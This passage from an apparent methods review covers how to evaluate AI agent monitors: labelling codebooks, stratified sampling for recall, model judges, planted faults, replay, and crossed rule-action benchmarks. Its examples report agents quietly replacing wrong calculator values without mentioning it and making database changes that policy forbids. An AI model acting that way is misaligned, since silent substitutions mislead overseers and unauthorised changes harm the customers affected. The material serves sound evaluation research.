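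The share of rules with a match nevertheless depended heavily on the definition of a match. It was about 4% when a built-in control had to cover the whole rule, including its condition, and about 14% when the control only had to target the right command. For example, a developer might write that the agent may run "npm publish", which releases a software package, only when making a release. A built-in control can block the command or ask the user every time, but it can't tell whether a release is being made, so this rule has a match only under the looser definition. Yan concludes that the high kappa shows that other people could reproduce the labels from the guide, not that the guide draws the boundary correctly.

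The practitioners and the language model also worked from the same table of built-in controls. After the labelling, Yan found that the table described one setting backwards, left out a feature and was imprecise about a third control. None of these mistakes changed a label, but one that did might have led everyone to the same wrong label, and agreement would have stayed high.

Like AgentTrust's rubric, a codebook can bring the monitor's rule back into human labels, for example by defining an unproductive call as one that repeats an earlier call. To check for this, someone who knows the work but hasn't read the codebook can judge a small sample.

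Changing a codebook to improve agreement can change what the labels measure. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two annotators judge whether customer-service agents had followed company policy. At first they agreed on 65% of 120 conversations. After a meeting, they decided to count an agent as compliant if the final state of the database complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was only 0.31 because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often. The new definition would be wrong for grading a guard that should stop the first mistake, because it excuses violations the agent later repairs.

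### Sampling to measure recall

The items the monitor flagged are the easiest to review. In the 10,000-call example, a person could label all 150 blocked calls, find that 90 were truly unproductive, and report a precision of 60%. Recall would remain unknown, because the 110 missed calls are among the 9,850 that the guard let through and the person did not label.

Suppose the evaluator also reviews a random 500 of those 9,850 calls. On average, the sample will contain 500 × 110/9,850, or about 6, of the misses. If it contains exactly six, the estimated number of misses among all 9,850 calls is 6 × 9,850/500, or about 118, and estimated recall is 90/(90 + 118), or 43%. That is close to the true figure of 45%, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 43 to 255 misses, which corresponds to recall between 26% and 68%.

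Stratified sampling makes better use of the same effort:

1. Divide the unflagged actions into groups, called strata, by something that is cheap to compute and likely to be related to misses.
2. Draw a random sample from each stratum.
3. Mix these items with a sample of flagged ones, and have annotators label them all blind.
4. Multiply the number of misses found in each stratum by the stratum's size divided by the number of items reviewed.
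5. Add the results to get the estimated number of misses.

With *N*ₕ actions in stratum *h*, *n*ₕ reviewed and *m*ₕ misses found, the estimated total is the sum of *m*ₕ*N*ₕ/*n*ₕ over all strata.

In the example, suppose 850 of the unblocked calls came soon after an error message, and these contain 80 of the 110 misses. The evaluator reviews 250 of these 850 calls and 250 of the other 9,000, and can expect to find about 24 misses in the first sample and one in the second. Each miss in the first sample counts as 850/250 = 3.4 misses and each in the second as 9,000/250 = 36, so the estimated total is 118. The typical error in this estimate is about 35 misses, compared with about 45 for a simple random sample of 500 calls.

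An evaluator who pooled the two samples without weights would find 25 misses in 500 calls, wrongly extrapolate to 492 misses overall, and report a recall of 15%. With the right weights, the evaluator can use the monitor's score to define the strata, because the score then determines only which calls people read, not how they label them.

The second part of the audit by Adeniji and colleagues shows how much the weights can matter with real data. Their detector flags what they call quiet replacement, in which an agent receives a wrong value from the calculator and uses a different one without repeating the calculation or mentioning the problem. The detector had flagged 1,020 events and left 2,148 unflagged. Annotators labelled 30 of each without knowing which had been flagged.

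One annotator could judge 23 of the flagged events and confirmed 20 of them, a precision of 87%. The same annotator found 10 quiet replacements among the 24 unflagged events that could be judged. Without weights, recall would be 20/30, or 67%. But applying the rates of 20/23 and 10/24 to all flagged and unflagged events gives about 887 and 895 quiet replacements, respectively, so estimated recall is 887/(887 + 895), or 50%.

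Even that figure depends on the definition. The detector's definition excludes cases where the agent repeated the calculation, as it had in eight of the 10 missed events. The other annotator rejected all eight, and if they don't count as misses, recall rises to 83%. Measured against the other annotator's labels, precision was 75% and recall was 71%.

Lazaridis and colleagues report a recall of 82%, but they don't weight it by how often the detector flags outputs in ordinary use. The detector had flagged about half of the outputs they audited, and reviewers found repetition in eight of the 40 it hadn't flagged. In a separate test, it flagged only 12% of outputs from unmodified models. If one in five of the other 88% contained repetition, recall in ordinary use would be about 37%. This figure is only an illustration, and the true share of missed cases is probably lower, because the audit deliberately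 included difficult unflagged outputs. Lazaridis and colleagues warn that their figures describe only the audited sample.

Large strata can make estimates unreliable even with the right weights. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) tested a program that searches the history of public security rules for changes that made a rule raise fewer alarms. One person labelled 60 changes the program had flagged and 15 from each of four unflagged groups. Estimated precision was 0.828 and recall 0.911, which implies about 130 missed changes. The largest unflagged group has 5,861 changes. A single miss among the 15 reviewed would have added about 390 to that estimate, so the reviewer must have found none. But zero misses in 15 items is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%, or about 1,060 missed changes, which would lower recall to about 53%. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give a separate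 interval for each group because a single interval would suggest too much precision.

Sampling also can't reveal misses among items that never entered the pool. Yan collected candidate security rules by searching for words such as "must" and "never". When an annotator read 50 complete files, the search had found only 63 of the 95 rules in them. Likewise, an evaluator who samples only write operations learns nothing about harmful reads.

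Precision depends on how common violations are, so Caldwell and colleagues kept violations at their natural rate instead of collecting extra ones. One of their recommended guards had 50% precision at that rate, but would have about 92% in a test set where half the calls were violations.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can label thousands of traces that nobody has time to read. It is sensible to choose a model from a different family than the monitor's, give it the same information as a human annotator, and hide the monitor's verdict. The evaluator then compares a random sample of the model's labels with blind human labels, separately for each kind of case. Many evaluators instead check only whether the model gives the same answer twice.

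Im found that a model judge can give consistent verdicts that often disagree with a benchmark's own scoring. In the study, gpt-4.1-mini twice judged the transcripts of 2,160 simulated conversations in which agents handled requests from airline and retail customers. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark counted as failures.

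The two blind annotators found 11 conversations in the labelled sample where an agent had changed the database when it should have refused. Im gave several models the full transcripts of the labelled conversations, with and without the company's policy.

| Judge | Wrong changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
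| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

These errors would carry over to any guard graded with the models' labels. If gpt-4.1 with the policy supplied the labels, a guard that stopped all 11 wrong changes would appear to have made 10 false blocks. If GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy supplied them, a guard could block the agent in 40 correct conversations and every block would be scored as correct. The stronger model flagged more conversations when it had the policy, but it was no better at distinguishing correct conversations from wrong ones.

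Im also tested a simple rule that fails a conversation if the agent changed data when the benchmark expected no change, or changed nothing when it expected a change. The rule caught all 11 wrong changes, but it could not have missed any, because a conversation counted among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the benchmark did not expect. A fairer test uses all 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of these. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

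Judges can also be biased towards labelling runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked a Mistral model whether agents had completed customer-service tasks, and it called 99% of the runs failures. About 90% of the runs really had failed, so the model's labels would mostly be correct even though it barely distinguished between runs. When they ranked the runs by the model's probability of failure, the AUC was 0.433, no better than chance.

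A labelling model also needs to know what the user asked for. Caldwell and colleagues first gave eight models only the general policy and the proposed call, and half of them caught at most 0.5% of the violations. Once the models could read the user's instructions, they caught between 60% and 94%. An evaluator who leaves out the instructions to save money could end up with labels that mark almost no violations.

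A model's score is circular if it is tested on labels it helped make. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other things, whether an agent's configuration gives it capabilities it doesn't need. For some configurations, a capability counts as unnecessary only if two particular models both flag it. Either of those models will have a recall of 100% on these labels, because it has already flagged every positive. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the score of a model that took no part in the labelling.

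### Faults planted in real runs

An evaluator can get labels without asking anyone for a judgement by planting a fault in a correct run and labelling the altered step as wrong. This gives an exact label with little effort, and it works best when each harmful case is paired with a closely matched benign one. But the edit may leave a mark that a monitor can detect without identifying the fault.

Zhao and colleagues found this problem in their own data. They linked each step of a run to the earlier step it depended on. To imitate an agent that uses outdated information, they took a link that pointed to the latest event on a file and pointed it to an older one. This edit breaks a regular pattern that links follow in unedited runs, so a simple program that checks only for the broken pattern detects the edit perfectly.

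They had set five conditions for planted faults:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. No program can detect it easily from the way it was made.
3. Altered and unaltered runs look alike in other respects.
4. The labels don't depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that the fault is real.

The edited links fail the second condition. In a second version, Zhao and colleagues changed a value inside a tool call and recalculated the links, which removed the mark. But only six of 660 runs had a suitable place to plant outdated information, and nobody has yet confirmed that the planted faults are real. Zhao and colleagues use both versions only to study how detectors work, not to judge which is better.

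Ordinary data can contain similar marks. One of the six sources of agent configurations in *CatchBench* always listed the needed capability first. A rule based only on list order identified all 510 unnecessary capabilities with no false alarms. A score averaged over all six sources would have hidden this, but Zhao and colleagues had recorded each configuration's source and how it was labeled.

### Replaying a run to find the decisive step

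Labels from database state can show that a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif also wanted to label the step at which failure became unavoidable, so they built SILENT-Bench, a collection of customer-service runs that a program can replay. It works in three steps:

1. Apply the correct sequence of actions to a fresh copy of the database to obtain the target state.
2. Replay the agent's changes one at a time.
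3. After each change, test whether the correct actions could still reach the target. The first change after which they can't is the decisive step.

Suppose an agent cancels a flight booking that it should only have modified. If the correct actions can no longer restore the booking, the cancellation is labeled the decisive step. The label depends on what can still be done in the database, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

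The method found a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human, and no earlier action had made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif labelled these runs by convention at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run.

The convention makes most of the labels easy to guess. Across the test sets examined, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures with a decisive step confirmed by replay, its accuracy fell to near chance. The recommended correction is to subtract the accuracy of the best such rule from a method's accuracy. The evaluator chooses that rule on half of the runs and measures its accuracy on the other half, so that the comparison doesn't favour the rule.

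Replay can't label most runs with real users, because it requires a known correct sequence of actions and an environment that a program can reset.

### Crossing rules with actions

A test of unauthorised actions should require the monitor to read both the rule and the action. Xiao's 64 pairs, in which a separate policy allowed or denied the same email reply, prevent a monitor from succeeding on the email alone. But the policy alone reveals the answer, so a monitor that ignored the email would get every case right. A crossed design closes both shortcuts. An invented example has two rules and two actions:

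| | Agent emails the report | Agent uploads the report to the portal |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: send reports only by email | allowed | violation |
| Rule: send reports only through the portal | violation | allowed |

If all four combinations are equally common, a monitor that reads only the rule or only the action will be right half the time.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a benchmark on this principle for programs that check text against regulations. They also deleted or swapped the governing rule in existing cases. This did not change the accuracy of any guard or of the detectors that read a model's internal activity. Some guards never receive the rule, so they could not have responded to it. One that does receive it identified the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases, but hardly changed its verdict when the clause was replaced with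 one permitting the conduct. Only models that reasoned step by step took the rule into account.

Earlier benchmarks had not revealed this because the wording of their cases indicated the answer. A program that uses only which words occur in a case, without access to the policy, could largely solve four of seven public benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.982 on one of them. Removing the most obvious clues may not help. In one dataset, each case ended with the regulator's decision, such as a fine for privacy violations. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the decision, their own detector's average AUC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the text also indicated the verdict.

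A crossed design shows whether a monitor uses the rule, but not how often it will make mistakes in ordinary work. Real requests don't come in balanced sets of four, so the evaluator still needs a natural sample to estimate precision and the false-block rate.

### Errors in benchmark labels

Labels that come with a published benchmark save all of this work and are usually independent of any particular monitor, but they are often wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, the July 2026 audit that described the missing "1628", found that experts disagreed with 92 of 496 benchmark labels (18.5%). If the experts were right, a perfect monitor would match only 81.5% of those labels, and any monitor that scored higher would have to reproduce some of the benchmark's mistakes.

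Im found a similar rate with a different method. In about 82% of conversations, after weighting, the benchmark's scoring agreed with the human verdict on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. Im also cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data in the benchmark's airline tasks broke the policy even though the final database was correct. An evaluator who relies on benchmark labels should have people review a random sample, including cases where the monitor and the benchmark agree.

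### What to report with a monitor's score

The following checklist draws on the practices and problems in these studies.

- **Definition.** Give the codebook, and the score under at least one other reasonable definition, as Yan does.
- **Origin of the labels.** State for each label whether it came from a person, a model, a planted fault or a rule, and give separate scores for each origin. Check with the Treatment-Invariance Test that the monitor's verdict doesn't change the label.
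- **Blinding.** List everything the labellers could see. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran marked the 15 of 120 items that their reviewer had discussed with an AI assistant.
- **Agreement.** Give kappa and the raw counts from before any discussion, along with the number of undecided items.
- **Sampling.** Give the size of each stratum, the number of items reviewed in it, and an interval for recall.
- **Prevalence.** State how common the target behaviour was in the test and how common it is likely to be in use.
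- **Simple baselines.** Include the score of a rule that uses only length, position or wording.
- **Incomplete runs.** Separate technical failures from the agent's own. In one test by Adeniji and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b answered 52% of the questions correctly when server errors counted as failures, and 97% when they were left out.
- **Evidence and version.** Keep the evidence for each label and the version of the program that made it. When Adeniji and colleagues applied a revised detector to the same traces, the number of undecidable events for one model fell from 12 of 17 to 2.
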